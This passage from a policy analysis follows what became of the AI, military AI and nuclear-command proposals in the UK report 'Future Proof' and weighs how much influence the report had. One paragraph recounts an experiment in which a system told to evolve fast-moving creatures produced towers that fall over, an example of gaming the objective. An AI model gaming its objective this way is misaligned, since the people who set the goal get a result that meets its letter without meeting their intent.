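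"Future Proof" gives no budget for this research, but it suggests possible funders, including the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), then a newly announced funder of ambitious science. In 2024 ARIA began Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that set out to give AI systems mathematical guarantees of safety, the most demanding form of assurance research. In July 2025 the AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund set up with foreign governments, companies and charities. It is hard to judge whether these sums are enough, because any increase would satisfy the report's recommendation to "invest further".

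### Military AI

Three of the proposals concerned the safety of military systems or the rules for using them. The cheapest, at £200,000 a year, was to stress-test computer and AI systems from development until just before retirement. Friendly hackers would attack the software and try to deceive the staff, and military exercises would include attempts to make the AI fail. Ord and colleagues stressed that testers needed an incentive to report problems, since people who have built or bought a system tend to play them down. At the rate Ord used, the budget would have paid for two officials, very few for a task that covered the armed forces' computers.

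The other safety proposal was a Defence Software Safety Authority, which would cost £5 million a year. The Defence Safety Authority already had branches for land systems, explosives, medical services and nuclear safety. The new branch would regulate systems that relied on AI, under a Joint Service Publication, which is a rulebook for the whole of defence.

The Ministry of Defence published its AI strategy in June 2022 with a companion policy on safety and ethics, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*. In a statement to Parliament, recorded in Hansard, a minister promised "robust" controls on military AI "throughout system lifecycles". The companion policy requires teams to regularly review and test the limits within which a system performs reliably, particularly if it keeps learning after deployment. The strategy added a centre to assess weaknesses in AI systems and threats to them.

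The UK Ministry of Defence also issued the rulebook, *Dependable AI in Defence* (Joint Service Publication 936). The Cove, an Australian Army website, dates version 1.1 to 13 November 2024. According to the ministry, senior officers for responsible AI make sure that their organisations have the right processes and a way to escalate problems.

These measures cover much of what Ord and colleagues wanted from lifelong testing, although there is no clear evidence of a permanent team of friendly hackers. Rather than create a new regulator, the UK Ministry of Defence in 2022 left AI with the existing Defence Safety Authority, which would "examine how AI capability can be assured in future". The authority is independent of the teams that build and use military systems, but the new senior officers belong to the organisations whose work they check. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience welcomed the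 strategy within a couple of weeks and said that the ministry still had to work out how to adapt its existing safety processes to AI, and when AI was the wrong tool.

The third proposal was that Britain adopt a definition of autonomous systems closer to those other countries used. In 2021 the Ministry of Defence counted a system as autonomous only if it could understand "higher-level intent and direction" and choose its own course of action without human oversight. A drone that found and attacked tanks by itself would not have qualified, because it would not understand its commander's aim. Ord and colleagues said the bar was so high "as to be almost meaningless".

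The 2022 policy was more practical. It stated that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any, and it ruled out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". That phrase is broad. The UK Ministry of Defence accepts that a person may exercise control in advance by setting the limits within which a weapon operates, and gives the example of a ship whose defences have to fire at a hypersonic missile before any human could react.

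The House of Lords committee on AI in weapons then suggested its own definition. It would count a weapon as fully autonomous if, after someone had switched it on, it could find, choose and attack targets with deadly force and needed nothing more from its operator. In February 2024 the UK Government refused to adopt this or any other official definition. Ministers feared that campaigners and other states would use a definition as the starting point for a treaty banning certain weapons, and that the ban might cover systems that could act alone even if their crews never let them do so. They added that adversaries would ignore the treaty.

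The worry about crews is reasonable, since a ship's defences might be able to fire unaided but always operate under close supervision. But a treaty could exempt such systems, and negotiating about weapons is difficult when one side declines to define them. Ord and colleagues had presented the definition as an obstacle to dialogue that Britain would be glad to remove, and did not consider that ministers might find the ambiguity useful.

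### AI and nuclear weapons

Ord and colleagues wanted Britain to keep AI entirely out of its nuclear command, control and communications, the systems that warn leaders of an attack, help them decide what to do and carry their orders to the forces. They also wanted Britain to persuade other countries to do the same. They argued that the history of near misses showed automation would raise the risk of an accidental launch without a matching benefit. They also wanted Britain to promise publicly not to conduct cyber operations, even for intelligence, against the nuclear command systems of countries in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. There is no clear evidence that Britain made that promise.

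Britain made a narrower promise. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022) commits it to "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times, "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems". The second phrase allows for AI in these systems, which *Future Proof* wanted to rule out. If an AI system analysed satellite data and reported incoming missiles, the prime minister might have only a few minutes to respond. A human would still make the decision, as Britain promised, but there might be no time to find out whether the report was wrong. The ministry also saw possible benefits, since better modelling and information might make a miscalculation less likely.

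A joint paper by the United States, France and Britain for that year's review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty went a little further. In the text published by the United Nations, the three governments promise human control and involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. "Informing" ought to include early warning. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* names the three signatories and adds that there are no agreed definitions or limits for AI in nuclear operations, so each government decides for itself how much involvement is enough.

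When the Lords committee asked ministers to lead efforts towards an international ban on AI in nuclear command, the UK Government only repeated its promise of human political control. On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly passed a resolution demanding human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, "including those that integrate artificial intelligence technology", by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations lists Britain among the nine, alongside the United States, France, Russia and North Korea. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* notes that China, India and Pakistan abstained.

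The resolution's central demand was close to what Britain had already said it would do, and it did not call for a ban on AI. Britain's vote against it does not cancel the earlier promise, but it does make it hard to describe Britain as leading the world towards an even stricter rule, which was the other half of the proposal in "Future Proof".

| Proposal in 2021 | Yearly price | Outcome | Date | Status |
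|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking AI progress | £600,000 | Testing and trend reports by the AI Security Institute | 2023–25 | Adopted |
| TechCongress-style scheme | £1.5m | Specialists at the AI Security Institute; no clear evidence of a wider scheme | 2025 | Unknown |
| No AI in nuclear command | None | Promise of human control; vote against UN resolution | December 2025 | Not adopted |
| Lifelong stress-testing | £200,000 | Rules for testing military AI | 2022–24 | Partly adopted |
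| New definition of autonomous weapons | None | Refusal to adopt any definition | February 2024 | Not adopted |
| Defence software regulator | £5m | New rulebook; no clear evidence of a separate regulator | November 2024 | Partly adopted |
| Free computing power | £35m | AI Research Resource, for wider uses | 2023 | Adopted |
| More AI safety research | None | Safeguarded AI and the Alignment Project | 2024–25 | Adopted |

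### Duties on AI companies

None of these proposals required anything of the companies that develop AI. On biosecurity, by contrast, *Future Proof* recommended that suppliers of synthetic DNA screen their orders, with regulation as a fallback if the industry did not manage this voluntarily. An AI developer could still train a powerful model and release it without telling the government or letting anyone test it first. The stress-testing was for the government's own systems. Researchers might have used the free computing power to audit commercial models, but only if the companies gave them access.

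When *Future Proof* was published in June 2021, ChatGPT's release was about a year and a half away, and few ministers would have seen a reason to regulate the companies behind such systems. By August 2023, the public had used them for months and the government was preparing an international summit on AI safety. *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk* (Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues, 2023), a joint paper by CLTR and a research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, turned to what developers should do. Jess Whittlestone, who had contributed to the AI chapter of *Future Proof*, was one of its five authors.

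Janjeva and colleagues replaced the three kinds of risk with three stages in the life of an AI system: design and training, first use, and gradual spread through society. This shifted the focus from what might go wrong to who could prevent it and when. They argued that if general-purpose models kept improving quickly, nobody could foresee all the harm they might do in hospitals, banks or power stations. Regulators in each sector would always be catching up, so some rules had to apply while a company was still building and testing its model.

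The paper's recommendations filled much of the gap. It proposed that developers share more information about their models with regulators, and that government, industry and civil society together design assessments of a model's likely effects before release and requirements to monitor it afterwards. It also asked ministers to explore licensing, registration and legal liability as ways of holding developers responsible. Finally, it called for a "red line" against autonomous agents, meaning AI systems that set themselves a series of tasks in pursuit of a goal, in the nuclear deterrent. This is narrower than the earlier call to exclude AI altogether, and probably easier for the Ministry of Defence to accept.

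The 2023 paper also recommended a systematic way to collect and analyse AI incidents. If a model gives dangerous medical advice in one hospital, other hospitals need to know, and a regulator that receives twenty such reports can look for a common cause. In 2024, CLTR recommended incident reporting again, this time to a parliamentary inquiry into the government's own use of AI. That spring it also completed a brief for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology on risk governance at the leading AI developers, meaning how a company decides who assesses a model's dangers and who can stop its release. CLTR intended the brief to inform both future regulation and the companies' own practice.

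The government had by then begun to test models itself. At the summit in November 2023, several leading companies agreed to let governments examine their new models before release, which gave the AI Safety Institute its first opportunities to do so. The agreement was voluntary, so a company could refuse to hand over a model.

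## How much influence the report had

By mid-2026 the British government had adopted three of the proposals in *Future Proof* and parts of seven more. It had also spent far more on AI safety than *Future Proof* recommended. This doesn't show that the report caused these decisions, since the government might have made them without reading it.

### Press and ministers

*Future Proof* was well received. Its authors wrote for the Guardian and WIRED, and within days of publication the American news site Axios called it "required reading for leaders around the world" in *The world needs a chief risk officer*, an article that took its headline from one of the report's proposals. Axios had already reported Ord's one-in-six estimate fifteen months earlier, when his book came out, in *What existential risk can teach us about the coronavirus pandemic* (2020).

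The science writer Tom Chivers (2021), who had written a book partly about existential risk, explained the danger from AI more clearly in UnHerd than the AI chapter of *Future Proof* had. He described an experiment in which programmers asked a system to evolve simulated creatures that could travel as fast as possible. They hoped for something that slithered or hopped, but the system produced tall, rigid towers that fell over in the right direction. Chivers also identified the surveys behind the dates he gave for human-level AI. Their median guess was a 50 per cent chance by 2050, and he warned that only about a third of the researchers had replied. His article could have helped an official defend the AI proposals to a sceptical minister.

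The best evidence of ministerial interest is a speech that Penny Mordaunt, then Paymaster General, gave six weeks after publication to launch a public call for evidence on the promised resilience strategy. In *Paymaster General Speech on National Resilience Strategy delivered on 13 July 2021*, Mordaunt (2021) said that the government needed to follow the work of "organisations like the Oxford Institute on the Future of Humanity" (evidently the Future of Humanity Institute) on AI, hostile acts and natural disasters. She did not mention CLTR or *Future Proof*, and the one danger she called "truly existential" was climate change, which Ord thinks a hundred times less likely than AI to cause an existential catastrophe. She or her speechwriter could have heard of the institute through Ord's book, or from any of the officials he had met, rather than through the report.

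Ord and Dannreuther replied that same week in the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's *Extreme risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*, praising the speech and offering *Future Proof* as the plan for carrying it out. In 2022 Ord and Mercer, joined by CSER's executive director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, tried again in a short follow-up paper, CSER's *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*. They dropped the prices and most of the 19 recommendations. They kept three lines of defence, the biosecurity centre, better tracking of AI and more technical experts, and asked for an NSRA that looked "well beyond two years" ahead.

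The follow-up paper also proposed that Britain give other countries a blueprint for three lines of defence, encourage yearly meetings of the world's chief risk officers, and work towards a treaty backed by UN Security Council resolutions. This was ambitious, since Britain had no chief risk officer itself.

### Private advice and personal careers

By spring 2024, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) was doing much of its work out of public view, and described much of its output as workshops, briefings and reports for the government. Between March and May, it took part in a roundtable with the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, and briefed Labour representatives on three lines of defence, weeks before their party won the general election. It also sent the Cabinet Office six commentaries on draft assessments of chronic risks. The UK Government's *Resilience to long term trends and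 transitions to 2050* (2022) gives AI, climate change and antimicrobial resistance as examples of such risks.

Commenting on a draft is probably a better way to change policy than publishing a report, because the official responsible for the draft has to decide what to do with each comment. The effect of those comments is also much harder for outsiders to check. The government has since published its Chronic Risks Analysis, but without the earlier drafts, outsiders cannot tell how much CLTR's six commentaries changed it, if at all.

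Several authors had worked in or close to government before they wrote *Future Proof*. According to the biography at the front of the report, Ord had already advised the Prime Minister's Office, the Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science. Mercer had been head of external affairs at the Department for International Development, according to CSER's *Angus Mercer*. Sam Hilton, who contributed the chapter on risk management, had spent five years as a policy adviser in the civil service, according to the APPG for Future Generations' *About the Secretariat*.

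Connections like these may have shaped policy more than anything in *Future Proof* did, but their influence is separate from the report's, since Ord could have kept advising officials even if CLTR had published nothing.

### Who claims the credit

Some supporters in the effective altruism movement have claimed that *Future Proof* influenced government policy "at the highest levels". They cite the National AI Strategy of September 2021, which includes a passage on artificial general intelligence (AGI).

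Founders Pledge, a charity that advises wealthy donors, makes more modest claims about CLTR's later work. Longterm Wiki's *Centre for Long-Term Resilience* reproduces part of the charity's assessment, which says that the Ministry of Defence adopted many of CLTR's recommendations in its AI strategy and that others went into the 2023 Biological Security Strategy. The supporting link for each claim leads to a post on CLTR's own website, and Founders Pledge's *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community* lists CLTR among the organisations it funds. It is normal in philanthropy for a funder to rely on a grantee's own account, but the assessment therefore adds little independent evidence.

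CLTR was vaguer about its influence in November 2024, when it announced its annual report for 2023. In the post, which Longterm Wiki's *2023 Annual Report* reproduces, it referred to its "achievements and high-impact activity" and said that Britain was becoming a world leader in AI safety. It did not say in the post how far its work had led to Britain's progress.

A claim of influence is easier to believe if the proposal came before the decision, few other people were making the same proposal, and officials or their documents named the report as a source. A claim that fails one of these tests may still be true, since officials often use an idea without saying where they found it. And a citation doesn't prove influence, because officials may cite a report only as a courtesy.

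### The wording of the AI strategy

*Future Proof* came out three months before the strategy, just early enough to have influenced it. That is late in the drafting of a government strategy, but not too late to add a paragraph. Most of the groundwork came from elsewhere. The AI Council, a committee of outside experts that advised ministers, had published 16 recommendations in January 2021, and the Montreal AI Ethics Institute notes that the strategy acknowledges the council's central role in gathering evidence.

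Ministers wrote of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", much as *Future Proof* described human-level AI that was "not aligned with human objectives and values", but AI safety researchers had been discussing this idea for years and Ord had put it in his book. The strategy's promise to monitor AI progress more closely is a better match, since *Future Proof* lists monitoring first among its AI proposals.

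The supporters who credit *Future Proof* cite no official who named it as the source, and they exaggerate when they say the strategy ends with a section on AGI. The last topic on the strategy's contents page before the next steps is "AI risk, safety, and long-term development" (UK Government), and AGI is only part of that topic. In their follow-up paper, Ord, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Mercer welcomed the passage as the first time the government had affirmed such a concern, but did not claim to have influenced it. Their silence is only weak evidence against the report's influence, because lobbyists have good reason to let ministers take the credit. *Future Proof* may well have helped, but the "highest levels" claim rests on little more than the order of events.

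### The longer horizon for risk assessment

The case is weaker still for the NSRA, which now assesses some risks over five years instead of two. In the Integrated Review of March 2021, three months before *Future Proof* came out, the government had already committed to reviewing its approach to risk assessment. In July, Mordaunt said that the review of the method was under way with help from outside partners.

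Many people wanted a longer horizon, including Sir Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser. He told the House of Lords committee on risk planning, "If you take a two year outlook, you get the wrong answer." Parallel Parliament's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023) records a speaker repeating his words. Ministers would have found it harder to ignore their own chief scientist than a small think tank. The committee then asked for a five-year horizon, and ministers agreed to it in their formal response.

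Ord may still have helped to persuade the committee's members through the plan he sent them in January 2021, but that was five months before *Future Proof* came out.

Other parts of the programme also had several sources. Covid-19 had made resilience an urgent subject for ministers, regardless of what think tanks wrote. Both the UK Government and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience trace the 2022 Resilience Framework to the Integrated Review. In December 2020, a parliamentary committee had called for a national biosecurity centre, and the follow-up paper credits that committee and FHI with the proposal.

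These rival explanations are partly connected to the report's authors, however. Bostrom, Ord's colleague at FHI, had pressed for attention to extreme risks in the Integrated Review's consultation. Chivers thought that Dominic Cummings, Boris Johnson's former chief adviser, had appreciated the value of such researchers. The ideas were reaching Whitehall by several routes before June 2021, and the follow-up paper says that officials were "already" exploring three lines of defence. *Future Proof* presented these ideas in a tidy, convenient form, but it is hard to identify any that it introduced.

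### Hilton's estimates

The most careful attempt to divide up the credit is a review of another organisation, the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations. MPs and peers founded this informal group in 2017 to resist short-term thinking in politics. Hilton ran its secretariat from 2019 to early 2021, starting with about £30,000. In December 2025, posting as weeatquince (2025), he reviewed what had become of the group's successes in *APPG for Future Generations past impact review and personal retrospective*.

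Hilton looked at two successes in risk management: the creation of the House of Lords committee, which Parliament confirmed in April 2020, and the government's promise in March 2021 to review its approach to risk assessment. He found they had led to "incremental, although not transformative" change. Risk assessment had noticeably improved, accountability had barely improved, and the rules on public spending had not changed. He lowered his rating of the impact from high to medium, with a question mark, because much of what the government does about these risks is secret.

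He then credited the group with 50 per cent of the useful work that people outside government did to bring about the change (its attribution), because CLTR and others had worked to get the recommendations adopted. He put the chance that the change would not have happened without the group (its counterfactual share) at 67 per cent.

Attribution has to add up to 100 per cent, since it divides a fixed amount of work. Counterfactual shares do not. If *q* is the chance that a change would have happened anyway without a given organisation, that organisation's counterfactual share is

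*c* = 1 − *q*.

Suppose the longer horizon needed one organisation to get a committee set up and another to hold ministers to their promises afterwards. It would have failed if either organisation had been missing, so *q* is zero for both, each has a counterfactual share of 100 per cent, and the total is 200 per cent. With ten such steps, the total would be 1,000 per cent. If two organisations had instead sent ministers the same proposal and either would have been enough, each share would be zero, and so would the total, even though ministers would have done nothing if neither had sent it.

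Hilton's 50 per cent therefore leaves at most 50 per cent of the work for CLTR and everyone else outside government. His 67 per cent is compatible with any counterfactual share for CLTR, from 0 to 100 per cent. Neither number measures the influence of *Future Proof*, because both successes came before it. Both are Hilton's estimates of what his own group achieved, and he had also contributed to *Future Proof*, so he was not a detached observer of either organisation.

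The scores can also change a lot. Hilton once gave the group 95 per cent of the attribution for the Scottish government's plan to appoint a commissioner for future generations. He later cut this to 45 per cent because other organisations had kept up the pressure since 2021, but left the counterfactual share at 95 per cent.

Hilton drew two lessons that are relevant to *Future Proof*. He thought he might have achieved more by working on specific risks and asking for specific policies, since general reform of how government works tends to be very slow. He also concluded that after a government commits to a change, someone has to keep pressing until it happens. Lord Mair, a member of the Lords committee, had called the government's response to the committee "very positive" because it accepted most of the recommendations at least in principle, according to the Cambridge Centre for Smart Infrastructure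 and Construction, which he founded. More than three years later, Hilton could find only minimal progress on accountability.

Hilton's own group could not do the follow-up work. By 2024 it depended on one person, and when a family emergency called her away, it lost its registration for over a year. Hilton had expected the group's achievements to fade and was surprised to find that other organisations had taken over the follow-up. CLTR was one of them, and its patient work after 2021 is a more plausible source of influence than the report's publication. Hilton was scornful of impact reports that count meetings and newspaper mentions as results. By his standard, the praise from Axios and the invitation to meet Donelan do not count as results until a policy changes.

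### Money, democracy and motive

CLTR has depended heavily on donors who share its concern with existential risk. By June 2022 it had received more than $2.8 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $100,000 from the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund. Open Philanthropy, a leading funder of effective altruist causes, later granted it £4 million over three years and promised to match up to £3 million that CLTR raised elsewhere (*The Centre for Long-Term Resilience*, 2024). If CLTR raised the full £3 million, Open Philanthropy would provide £7 million of the resulting £10 million.

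A think tank with one main donor might hesitate to reach a conclusion that donor would dislike, such as that AI deserved less attention than floods. But the Open Philanthropy money was for general support, which leaves CLTR to decide how to spend it, and the matching offer rewarded CLTR for finding other donors. CLTR had also received over £1 million from a private foundation with different interests, including aid to poorer countries. The 2024 grant came too late to have affected *Future Proof*. Even so, donors can shape a field without interfering in anyone's work, by choosing which organisations survive. The all-party group lapsed partly because it lacked the steady funding to hire cover for its one member of staff.

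*Democratising Risk* (2021), by Carla Zoe Cremer of FHI and Luke Kemp of CSER, made a deeper criticism from inside the same two institutes. They called on existential risk researchers to diversify their field and make its policy recommendations more democratic. In the book version, they set out the reasoning that worried them. This reasoning starts from the belief that a technologically advanced future could contain enormous value, treats any failure to reach that future as an existential catastrophe, and concludes that humanity has an overwhelming duty to prevent such a failure, by exceptional actions if necessary. Anyone who accepts all of this might feel entitled to override people who want a different future. Cremer and Kemp acknowledged that many works in the field adopt only parts of it.

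*Future Proof* proposed ordinary arrangements. Ministers would have remained responsible for risks, and Parliament would have overseen an independent institute, giving elected politicians more to scrutinise. The criticism applies more strongly to how the proposals were developed and promoted. A small group of experts wrote them, several of the same people advised or sat on the committee that considered similar ideas, and CLTR then pursued them in private meetings. The public had no particular part in deciding which catastrophes mattered most. Anyone could respond to Mordaunt's call for evidence, but responding is easier for an organisation with paid staff and a Cabinet Office contact than for a private citizen.

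*Future Proof* is open about its motives, despite a related complaint that it hides them behind the ordinary language of national security. Ord and colleagues define existential risk near the front and print the one-in-six estimate beside it. In their reply to Mordaunt, Ord and Dannreuther wrote of "the premature extinction of humanity" and compared the odds to Russian roulette (Centre for Long-Term Resilience). Chivers told his readers that some of these risks could kill "every last one of us".

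Longtermists think extinction would be far worse than a disaster that most people survive, mainly because of the immense number of people who might otherwise live in the future. *Future Proof* says almost nothing about this argument. Leaving it out is defensible because the lives and money at stake today are enough to justify better pandemic planning. The omission matters more when officials have to choose between risks, because someone who gives great weight to future generations will rank AI far higher than someone thinking about the next ten years.
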